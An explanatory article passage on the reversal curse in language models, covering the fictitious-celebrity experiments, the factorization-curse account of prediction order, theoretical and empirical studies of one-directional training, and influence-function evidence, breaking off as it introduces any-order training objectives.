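# Prediction order as an explanation of the reversal curse in language models

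## What is the reversal curse?

The reversal curse is a failure of recall in which a language model learns a fact from sentences that name one entity before another, but later cannot produce the first entity when a question supplies the second. After training on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", a model may well answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" but not "Who was the first woman to travel to space?". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and the standard experiments.

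Researchers write the training sentence as "A is B", where A is the entity mentioned first and B the one mentioned second. In a forward query, the model is given A and should produce B, and in a backward query it is given B and should produce A.

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "Tereshkova" might enter the model as "Ter", "esh" and "kova". Its basic output is a conditional probability, the probability of some tokens given others as input. The forward query about Tereshkova depends on p(B given A), and the backward query depends on p(A given B). Both express the same fact, but a model can have a good estimate of one and a useless estimate of the other. One explanation is the order of prediction, since a model that only predicts later tokens from earlier ones gets no direct training on p(A given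 B).

### The fictitious celebrities

To test for the curse one has to know which order a model met in training, and for real facts nobody outside the developer does. Berglund and colleagues therefore used facts that no model could have met. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities with matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and then fine-tuned existing models on them. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new text.)

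The invented people fell into three groups of 30. In the training sentences, the name always came before the description for the first group and after it for the second. The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that facts can appear in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, which makes 3,600 training examples. The test used phrasings that were not in the training set, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows.

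| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The diagonal is the interesting comparison. Asking for a name from a description is not hard in itself: the model managed it 96.7% of the time for people whose descriptions had come first in training. For people whose names had come first, the same kind of question got nothing. (The 50.0% is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

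A model that scores zero may still have learned something. Training could raise the probability of the correct name from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model would still never output it. So Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each, and none of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. The random name was slightly more likely on average in eleven of the twelve, but the runs share the same 30 facts, so this is weak evidence of a real difference.

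Berglund and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, repeated the test on Llama-1 (a model family from Meta), and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, but backward accuracy stayed near zero. They also found the effect in an experiment that didn't involve names, in which they trained Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. Accuracy on held-out questions was above 80% when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but below 7% when the answer came first, a level they attributed to chance.

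One limitation is that fine-tuning on a few thousand synthetic sentences differs greatly from the original training of a large model. Berglund and colleagues cite concurrent work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and also found no generalization to the reverse order.

### Real parents and children

The best-known illustration comes from a looser test in the same paper, in which Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they then asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though they asked ten times and counted a single correct answer as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

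These 2023 results are weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities. The two percentages have different denominators, because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the other direction. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the second figure, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data. Berglund and colleagues suspect that sentences with the parent first are rarer, which seems likely, but an obscure name may also be a poor cue whatever the order of the training sentences.

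### Recall from weights and reasoning in the prompt

A model can get a fact from its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or from the prompt, which is the text the model receives along with the question. The reversal curse concerns facts stored in the weights.

Language models can reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues repeated the celebrity test without fine-tuning, putting the statement in the prompt in one order and asking for it in the other, with three worked examples of the task. GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest model, with 350 million, scored 100% in one direction and 96.67% in the other. Both entities are in the prompt, so the model only has to copy the right one. Without the statement, it has to recall the name from its weights when given the description.

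The reversal curse therefore does not come from an inability to handle inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, reaches the same conclusion with evidence from training. It used a knowledge graph (a set of entities joined by named relations) to separate the effect of order from the meaning of the relation. Once the training data contained both orders, forward and backward accuracy were nearly identical on one of its tasks, and the study attributes the failure to order.

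### Which facts have a reverse

"A is B" is shorthand that misleads if taken literally, because a sparrow is a bird but a bird is not necessarily a sparrow. Similarly, "Alice likes Bob" implies "Bob is liked by Alice" but not "Bob likes Alice", so a model that declines to infer the latter has made no mistake. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang et al., 2023) defines the curse using a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". The model handles "a R b" but struggles with "b R⁻¹ a". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin et al., 2026) likewise counts only backward queries whose answer follows from the fact the model learned.

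A fair test also needs a backward query with a single answer. Asking where a film premiered meets this standard, but "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many correct answers, so even someone with perfect recall couldn't know which one was expected. The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description is meant to fit exactly one person.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

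Both kinds of test have more recent versions. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models given ordinary fine-tuning on Berglund's dataset of invented celebrities still fail completely on reversed questions, even with several attempts. Training the model to write out its reasoning (usually called thinking) before it answers improved the results, but only partly. Putting the facts in the prompt worked best.

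Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on real facts, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote questions in both directions. The forward direction follows the order in which the two entities appear in the source article. To separate poor recall from missing knowledge, they looked at facts that a model could complete when given the original passage leading up to the answer. On these facts, 12 of the 13 models did worse backward. GPT-5 with thinking off answered 82.9% correctly in the forward direction and 74% in the backward direction. With thinking on, the gap shrank to 2 points.

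The 9-point gap is much smaller than the collapse to zero in 2023, but the two results measure different things. A fact on Wikipedia has probably appeared elsewhere on the web in both orders, and every sentence in the opposite order teaches the model the backward query directly. The Wikipedia test therefore shows how much the asymmetry still hurts performance in practice, but not how a model handles a fact it has seen in only one order.

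Calderon and colleagues also found that backward questions were no harder than forward ones in multiple-choice form, and were easier for nine of the models. They infer that the models store the association in both directions and merely fail to retrieve it. This inference seems too quick, because a backward multiple-choice question lists A among its options. A model could start from each option, recall forward, and pick the one that leads to B, which requires only p(B given A). Thinking might help in a similar way, by letting the model write down candidate names and check them, although Calderon and colleagues think it mainly makes stored facts easier to retrieve.

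### What a model predicts and what it can use

The explanations of the curse depend on how training works, so we need a few more terms. We will use the sentence "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" as the example for all of them.

Training scores each prediction, usually with the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token is "space" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if the model gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Tokens on which the training procedure computes this loss are called prediction targets. Other tokens may serve only as input.

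In next-token prediction, the method behind GPT and Llama, each token in turn is the target and the tokens before it are the input. The loss for a whole sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

In the example sentence, the model predicts "was" from "Tereshkova", then "the" from "Tereshkova was", and so on until it predicts "space". A model trained this way is called a left-to-right, or autoregressive, model.

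Masked training replaces some tokens with blanks and trains the model to predict them. Given "____ was the first woman in space", for example, the model has to predict "Tereshkova". The loss is again −log p, but summed only over the blanks, with the rest of the sentence as input. Google's BERT was trained this way, and masked diffusion models extend the method to writing whole texts.

Attention is the operation that a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, uses to combine information from different positions in the text. Under causal attention, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the model's internal representation of "first" can include information from "Tereshkova was the" but not from anything after "first". Under bidirectional attention, it can also include information from "woman in space". The attention mask is the rule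 that determines which positions each position can draw on, and it is unrelated to the blanks used in masked training.

The objective determines which tokens the model must predict, and the attention mask determines which tokens it can use to predict them. The two usually come in fixed pairs. GPT and Llama combine next-token prediction with causal attention, and BERT combines masked training with bidirectional attention. But other combinations are possible. Lv and colleagues describe prefix language models, which read the opening of a text with bidirectional attention and then predict the rest from left to right. If the opening is "Tereshkova was", such a model has bidirectional attention over those words but never has to predict the name. A model with causal attention can also be given the sentence with the name left blank, and then trained to write the name afterwards. It still attends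 only to earlier tokens, but "Tereshkova" is now a target, and the model can use "the first woman in space" to predict it.

GPT-style and BERT-style models differ in both training objective and attention mask. If a BERT-style model does better on backward queries, the comparison alone does not show whether the objective, the mask, or both caused the difference.

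## Why would left-to-right prediction cause it?

Berglund and colleagues only briefly sketch a cause. When a model is trained on "A is B", the update may change its internal representation of A to carry information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B too, so that it carries information about A. But they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether anyone will later ask for A.

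*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) treats the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem with training objectives, in which a model learns the probability of a sentence by predicting its tokens in one order but gets a different probability when it predicts them in another.

### One probability, many orders

The probability that a whole sequence of tokens occurs is called a joint probability. The chain rule of probability breaks it into conditionals, and with two tokens there are two ways to do this:

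$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2).$$

Each of these products is a factorization. A sequence of D tokens has D! of them (D × (D − 1) × … × 1), one for each order in which the tokens could be predicted. If σ is an order, σ(t) is the position it puts in step t, and σ(<t) stands for the positions before that step, then

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{D} \log p(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}).$$

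"Tereshkova was the first woman in space" has seven words. Even if each word were a single token, the sentence's probability could be factorized in 5,040 different orders, and next-token prediction uses only the left-to-right one.

*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a true probability distribution, factorizing in any token order gives the same probability for the sequence. Each conditional probability is a ratio of two joint probabilities, and multiplying the ratios cancels everything except the probability of the full sequence.

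The total loss is the same in both directions, but the individual predictions can be very different. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 products of two single-digit numbers, written in the form 3 × 4 = 12. From left to right, even a perfect model can only guess the two factors, so each has a loss of ln 9, or about 2.2. The digits of the product then add no loss. From right to left, the loss is 1.91 on the final 2 (12 of the 81 products end in 2), 1.10 on the 1, 1.39 on the 4 and zero on the 3. Both totals are about 4.39, but the left-to-right model has learned to multiply, while the right-to-left model has learned to find factors.

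### The two-token case and the definition

Kitouni and colleagues begin with a sequence of two tokens, for which the left-to-right loss is

$$L_{\text{AR}} = -\log p_\theta(x_1) - \log p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training lowers this loss by raising the product of the two probabilities. If the chain rule held for the model's outputs, the right-to-left product p_θ(x₂) p_θ(x₁ given x₂) would rise with it. But the chain rule relates conditionals that all come from one distribution. A network computes each of its outputs separately, from whatever input it receives, and nothing in its design forces the outputs for different inputs to fit together.

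Kitouni and colleagues' Definition 1 generalizes this to any length. Let σ₀ be the order used in training. A model has the factorization curse if, for some other order σ,

$$\prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_t p_\theta(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)}).$$

In particular, a model can be optimal in its training order and still do badly in another.

### A thousand pairs

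A model could be perfect in one direction and useless in the other. Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 equally common two-token sentences, each a name aᵢ followed by a description bᵢ, and no two people share a name or a description. A perfect left-to-right model assigns probability 1/1,000 to each name and then probability 1 to the matching description. Its loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, on every sentence, and no model can have a lower average loss.

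These forward probabilities determine the backward ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a_i \mid b_i) = \frac{p(b_i \mid a_i)\,p(a_i)}{\sum_j p(b_i \mid a_j)\,p(a_j)} = \frac{1 \times 0.001}{0.001} = 1.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all 1,000 names, but only aᵢ contributes, because no other name is followed by bᵢ. So the model's forward probabilities imply that the name before bᵢ was certainly aᵢ.

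Suppose someone prompts the network with bᵢ and reads off its next token. During training, the network made predictions from only 1,001 inputs, namely the empty start of a sentence and the 1,000 names. It never had to continue a text that began with a description, so the loss is the same whether it answers this prompt with aᵢ with certainty, guesses evenly among the names, or produces another description.

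But a model could still find the answer by trying each candidate in the forward direction, as it could on a multiple-choice question. The probability of bᵢ is 1 after aᵢ and 0 after the other 999 names. If an imperfect model instead gives each correct description a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the wrong ones, Bayes' rule still puts the probability of aᵢ given bᵢ at 0.9. The weights therefore contain the information needed for the backward query, even if the model can't retrieve it directly from a backward prompt.

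This method is hard to use because it needs a list of candidates. A three-token name drawn from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens could be any of more than 10¹⁴ strings. The model could be used to generate plausible names for testing, but a name it rarely produces might take a very long time to appear. Luo and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible, for a large body of text, to estimate the conditional probabilities of one order by sampling from a model trained in another.

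For some relations, the backward direction is also harder to compute. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which one direction is harder because it requires factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, and the product determines the primes, but no efficient method for recovering them on ordinary computers is known. Names and descriptions don't have this problem, since a table with the columns swapped would answer every backward query. Computational difficulty therefore can't explain why a model fails to name the director of an invented film.

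### Looking up a player by his statistics

Kitouni and colleagues' argument also applies to questions that don't look like reversals. They imagine a model trained on a database of soccer players where each entry gives a player's name, then attributes such as position, nationality and match history. Even if the model memorizes every entry, a user may ask for players of a certain nationality who play in a certain position. The model must then predict names from attributes, which it was never directly trained to do. Kitouni and colleagues expect it to make up answers that don't match the data, and they suggest that this gap in training causes some errors usually attributed to hallucination.

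These queries differ from the thousand pairs in two ways. Many players can share an attribute, so the correct probability may be spread over several names. If 20 of 1,000 equally common players are goalkeepers, Bayes' rule gives each a probability of 1/20 when the query is "goalkeeper". A query can also use any combination of attributes, including ones that aren't next to each other in the entry. Training on each entry in reversed order would teach the model to predict the name from all the attributes together, but not from position and nationality alone.

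The soccer database is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that hallucinations arise in this way. But it shows that the argument is about which tokens the model is given and which it has to predict, not just whether it can infer "B is A" from "A is B".

### A matter of degree

A weakness of Definition 1 is that almost any real model meets it. Two products of many separately computed probabilities will rarely match to the last decimal place, even if the model was trained in every order. The definition also excludes some useless models. For example, a model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, whatever the context, has learned nothing, but it doesn't have the factorization curse because it gets the same product in every order.

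Experiments that train a separate model for each order give some evidence of how closely two orders can agree. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models to predict either the next token or the previous one. In English, the average loss per token was 2.88 forward and 2.902 backward, a difference of 0.76%. In French, the difference was 2.65%. Luo and colleagues criticize this and several other earlier comparisons for changing more than the order of the tokens. They trained 27 GPT-2 models of three sizes on neuroscience papers in forward, backward and scrambled order. The forward and backward models' results had a correlation above 0.99 across texts, but the forward models did slightly better and their advantage grew with size. The models trained on scrambled text did much worse, even though the theory predicts the same total loss for them too. Luo and colleagues attribute the differences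 to attention's bias toward certain positions.

These experiments don't test Definition 1 directly, since it compares two orders within one model. They do suggest that exact agreement is too strict a standard, because even models trained specifically on each order don't reach the equal losses that theory predicts. The gap between forward and backward losses is small, so networks of this kind can probably predict backward in general. But these losses are averaged over every token in ordinary text, and few of those tokens are names, so a model could fail to recall names without changing the average much.

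So the size of the inequality matters. In the example of the thousand pairs, suppose that a model gives the right probability to bᵢ and then gives every name the same probability. Its backward product is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, which adds 6.9 to the loss. If it gave the correct name a probability of one half, the extra loss would be only 0.69, and it would often answer correctly. Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned models were close to the first case, since they gave the correct name no detectable advantage over a random one. The failure that needs explaining is therefore much larger than the inconsistency that Definition 1 requires.

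### A question is a new sentence

There is a more serious gap between the mathematics and the questions people ask. Factorization concerns a single sequence whose tokens keep their positions while the order of prediction changes. Read strictly from right to left, the example sentence is "space in woman first the was Tereshkova", which is not a question anyone would ask. Among the 5,040 orders, the closest match to the backward query is one that predicts the name last, so the model has to fill the blank in "____ was the first woman in space".

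Kitouni and colleagues treat answering a backward question as roughly equivalent to filling this blank. They say in an appendix figure caption that this is "only approximate", because an answer may need extra words such as "The answer to the question is". They assume that such differences generally matter little compared with the entities and the relation, and call this a "weak assumption", meaning a mild one.

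It seems less mild for a left-to-right model. The model can't fill a blank at the start of a sentence directly, so the user has to write a new sentence that starts with the description, such as "The first woman in space was". In the example of the thousand pairs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that aᵢ was first, given that bᵢ was second, but completing the prompt requires the probability that a token comes second, given that bᵢ is first. No sentence in the training data begins with bᵢ, so the data don't determine that probability, and a model that completes the prompt incorrectly may still model its training data perfectly.

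Reversing a fact can also change the word for the relation. Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, give the example of "Tom is the parent of John" and "John is the child of Tom". The second sentence uses the word "child", which reordering the first cannot produce.

Berglund and colleagues had a different reason for expecting models to generalize. They treat "B is A" as a separate sentence that becomes more likely once "A is B" has appeared, because people vary the order in which they mention things. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence after learning the original. Their expectation is based on how people write, whereas the equality of factorizations is a theorem. A model can fail on reversed questions without violating that equality, and vice versa.

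For this reason, a model trained to fill in the blank may not be able to answer the question. It has to use the same fact in a sentence where the parts of the fact appear in different positions, often with different wording.

### What the explanation has to establish

The claim that prediction order causes the reversal curse is really three claims, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

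The most secure part of the explanation is that if a fact appears only as "A is B", the loss formula has no term for predicting A from B. Jeon and colleagues likewise write that the forward example doesn't directly reinforce the backward prediction. In the sentence "Tereshkova was the first woman in space", there are 448 ways to predict one word from some, all or none of the other six, and next-token prediction trains seven of them. Real text is less one-sided, because a document may state this fact and later continue, "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova…". The model then has to predict the name after the description, but it can copy the name from the earlier sentence, so this may train recall less than the same words in a separate document would.

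The direction comes from the order of the text, not from the loss formula. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) emphasizes that next-token prediction has no built-in direction, and cites work in which models trained on fully reversed text learned about as well as ordinary ones. This is compatible with Kitouni and colleagues' argument. If the tokens of "A is B" were fed in backward, the loss would train the model to predict A from B and would have no term for predicting B from A.

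A further claim is that nothing else in training ties the two conditionals together. This doesn't follow from the missing term, because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes it more likely to output bᵢ after aᵢ will usually also change what it outputs after bᵢ, and that change could favor aᵢ. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of language models, argued in a 2023 thread that the change won't favor aᵢ. On his account, the model stores the fact as an entry in a one-way lookup table, where part of the network recognizes the input "Tom Cruise" and triggers the output "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The reverse fact would need a part that recognizes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and triggers "Tom Cruise". That part would use different parameters, which get no signal from training on the forward sentence.

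Nanda's account is an intuition about how transformers work rather than a measurement. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model, in which training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse direction at zero. But real networks could behave differently, and Berglund and colleagues note that their sketch doesn't rule out a model that has learned to store facts symmetrically.

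The last claim is that adding the missing predictions is enough to fix the failure. Kitouni and colleagues propose objectives that average over all orders of prediction, and report that these help in controlled tests. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, conclude from four reversal benchmarks that success requires training in which the earlier entity is a prediction target. Such training could still not be enough if the model can't apply what it learned to a new sentence. They also find signs that their successful models store the two directions separately. If so, the added predictions may work by teaching the model each fact twice, without giving it a general ability to reverse what it knows.

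## Does training in one direction leave the other unchanged?

A model trained only on "A is B" might still learn p(A given B) as a side effect, even though its loss has no term for it. Whether this happens depends on how the weights are arranged in the network and on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss.

Suppose a model is just a table of scores, with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. Training on "Tom is the parent of John" raises the score in Tom's row and John's column. The backward query depends on the score in John's row and Tom's column. If the table has to be symmetric, the two scores are always equal, so the model learns both directions at once. If every score can change separately, training leaves the backward score unchanged, even though this table fits the forward sentence as well as the symmetric one does.

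### A transformer that reduces to a table

Zhu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer behaves like the table with separate scores. Their sentences have three tokens, such as "Tom → John" and "John ← Tom", where "→" means "is the parent of" and "←" means "is the child of". Some pairs appear in both orders during training, and others in only one. The model is then tested on the missing order.

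The network has a single attention layer. Each token has an embedding, which is a list of d numbers, and the matrix U holds all the embeddings. The layer's other weights are the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. Zhu and colleagues multiply these out into two tables with a row and a column for each of the M tokens in the vocabulary:

$$Z = \frac{U W_Q W_K^\top U^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad Y = U W_V^\top U^\top.$$

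Z determines how much attention each token pays to the others, and Y determines which output tokens it favors. When the model predicts the last token of a sentence, it attends from the arrow, and the analysis assumes that the arrow doesn't attend to itself. Only the first token is left, so it gets all the attention whatever Z contains. The prediction then depends on a single row of Y:

$$p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) = \frac{\exp(Y_{x_1,x_3})}{\sum_{x'} \exp(Y_{x_1,x'})}.$$

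A training step on "Tom → John" changes only Tom's row. If η is the learning rate and p is the model's probability for a token before the step, the step adds η(1 − p) to John's score and subtracts ηp from every other score in the row. With 1,000 tokens, all scores at zero and a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises John's score to about 0.5 and the probability of "John" after "Tom" from 0.1% to about 0.16%. John's row is still all zeros. Zhu and colleagues call this one-way change weight asymmetry.

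Their main theorem follows the same process to the end of training. After t steps on a dataset of N sentences, the probability of the correct last token in a training sentence is at least

$$1 - (M-1)\left(\frac{M \eta t}{N}\right)^{-c}$$

for some positive constant c, so it approaches 1. For a missing order it never exceeds 1/M, which is a random guess. The theorem assumes that all scores start at zero, that every entity is a single token, that the vocabulary has far more than 100 tokens, and that the learning rate lies within a certain range. Jeon and colleagues derive the same asymmetry for sentences of two tokens.

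### How much the proof shows

These simplifications nearly guarantee the result. The prediction doesn't depend on the second token, so the model gives the same answer after "John →" as after "John ←" and can't learn from the pairs trained in both orders that the arrows are inverses. The theorem therefore shows that learning one fact doesn't accidentally teach its reverse, but it gives little evidence about whether a more capable model could learn a rule for reversing facts.

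The result also depends on the starting values. If "Tom → John" is the only training sentence that contains John, John's row has no effect on the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't change it. The row stays at zero only because it started there. A model that started with a high score for Tom in that row would keep it and answer the backward query correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also analyze training as if each score in Y could change separately. In a real transformer, the scores are products of shared weights, so changing Tom's embedding changes both his row and his column. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may link the two directions, but argue that the correlation is weak.

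Their second proof allows for some sharing. Here each token has a fixed random embedding, and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a single matrix that training adjusts. A step on one pair now slightly changes the scores of other pairs. If L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the missing reverse sentence, then with high probability

$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

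where ε can be as small as we like if the embeddings are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, training could cut the forward loss to a thousandth of its initial value, and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of where it began. This result covers small random starting weights, and also pretrained weights that give the new pairs nearly uniform probabilities.

The proof requires very long embeddings. For ten pairs and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, each embedding must contain more than 10¹⁴ numbers, while a small GPT-2 model uses 768. Random embeddings as long as the proof requires are almost exactly perpendicular, so updating one pair has very little effect on another. Zhu and colleagues report that much shorter embeddings also produce the curse in experiments, but the proof does not cover them.

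They also discuss two ways to tie the directions together. The first is to restrict the weights so that learning "A → B" also raises the probability of "B ← A". They consider this impractical for a general language model, which would need such a restriction for every relation. The second is a symmetric loss, but a model trained with it on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John".

### Deeper networks

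Zhu and colleagues then trained multi-layer models with the GPT-2 design, in which the arrow can affect the prediction. The standard version had 24 layers and a vocabulary of 800 tokens, and its training data contained 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models predicted the training sentences almost perfectly but, on average over ten runs, did no better than random guessing on the missing orders. The models' scores for one entity given the other were high for the orders in the training data and close to zero for the missing ones, as the theorem predicts for a single layer.

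The failure persisted in every variation they tried:

| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 20, 50, 200, 800 and 2,000 tokens |
| Depth | 12, 24 and 48 layers |
| Positional encoding (how the model gets information about token positions) | none, absolute and relative |
| Entity length | 1, 2 and 3 tokens |
| Embeddings | trainable and frozen |

The smallest vocabulary allowed only one test sentence, so that result is weak evidence on its own. Together, however, the experiments make it unlikely that the curse depends on a one-layer model or one-token names.

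These datasets are also unusually arbitrary, since nothing about the token for Tom helps predict the token for John. Zhu and colleagues trained models on "A → B" and "B → C" and tested whether they could infer "A → C". The models failed when the tokens were unrelated but succeeded when all three entities in a chain shared a token. Zhu and colleagues report the shared-token variant only for chains of facts, and real names rarely share tokens with the matching descriptions, so shared tokens may not help much with reversal. Still, the result shows that gradient descent can find a general rule when the tokens make one easy to express.

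### A hundred thousand biographies

The 140 examples may be too few for a model to learn how to reverse a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used 50,000. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six sentences giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The name always came first. For half of the people, the training data also included backward questions with answers, such as a request for the name of the person born on a certain date in Princeton. Allen-Zhu and Li then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

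Accuracy was close to zero on all ten kinds of question, which gave between one and six attributes and asked for a first name or a full name. Even with all six attributes in the question, the models couldn't produce the first name, although there were only 400 to choose from. Learning the biographies and the questions together or one after the other made no difference. Missing knowledge can't explain this, since models trained on five shuffled versions of each biography answered forward questions about the people in the test half with an average accuracy of over 96%. A later version of the paper reports the same failure with 5 million people and models about 5.5 times as large.

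In one of the datasets, the full name opened every sentence of a biography, so the model had to predict the name again right after reading an attribute. The loss therefore included terms for predicting the name from text that contained the attributes. Backward accuracy still stayed near zero, probably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence instead of recalling it. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the first appearance of the name to after some of the attributes. It seems that backward recall requires the earlier entity to be a prediction target in a place where the model can't copy it.

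Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous sentence 0.8% of the time. They offer this 2023 result only as an illustration, because nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data. GPT-4 did better with Bible verses, where it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after verses in its training data, so each step is a forward recall.

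Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", and blame left-to-right training. The conclusion is too strong, since *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* reports that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts once its training data includes certain extra sentences. Their explanation may be right, but the inverse-search experiments don't test it, because every model in them predicted from left to right. Allen-Zhu and Li left out BERT-style models, saying that these already struggle with forward recall.

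### The influence of a single sentence

Synthetic datasets leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text behave the same way. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how one additional training sentence would change the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function approximates this change without retraining the model. If f is the log probability of the answer and L(z) is the loss on the added sentence z, the influence of z is

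$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

Each ∇ lists how much a quantity would change per unit change in each weight. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would move if z counted slightly more in training, and multiplying it by ∇f gives the resulting change in the answer's log probability. H is far too large to invert exactly for such models, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation. They included only the weights outside the attention operation.

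*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports an effect of word order, first noticed in real training data. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before George Washington's name. The paper then tested invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sentences stayed highly influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the fact about him.

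Translation showed a similar pattern. For a prompt that asked for a Mandarin translation of an English text, one training passage with the English before the Mandarin had an influence of 0.116. Swapping the two languages reduced the influence to 0.030, and the Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020. The English text therefore added 0.096 when it came first but only 0.010 when it came second.

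Grosse and colleagues suggest that the network's layers explain this. A transformer processes the words it has read from its lower layers upward, and works out the next word in its upper layers. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would then change how the lower layers handle his name as an input, while the backward query needs the upper layers to produce it as an output. Unless the layers share weights, updating the lower ones doesn't directly change the upper ones. This hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues' model has only one layer and uses the same embedding for a token as input and as output.

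The influence estimates may be unreliable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't always produce a corresponding change in its behavior. The word-order result is more credible than a single score, since it compares sentences with nearly the same words, and the estimates did change when the meaning changed. But an influence function only describes small changes around the final weights. Grosse and colleagues note that a model might learn to generalize across word orders over a full training run, through changes that this approximation misses.

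## How does training in every order work, and what does it cost?

If training on "A is B" leaves the backward prediction almost unchanged, an obvious remedy is to add that prediction to the loss. If A and B were marked in each sentence, a training procedure could show the model B and train it to predict A. An any-order objective doesn't need these marks, because it averages the loss over all the orders in which a model could predict the tokens, and in some of those orders every token of B comes before every token of A.

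Training in every order predates large language models. In *A Deep and Tractable Density Estimator*, Uria, Murray and Larochelle (2013) wanted a network that could predict any value in a row of data from any of the others. There are far too many orders to train a separate network for each, so they trained one network for all of them, sampling orders at random.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose the training procedure draws an order σ at random, with all D! orders equally likely. If E_σ stands for the average over orders, the any-order loss is

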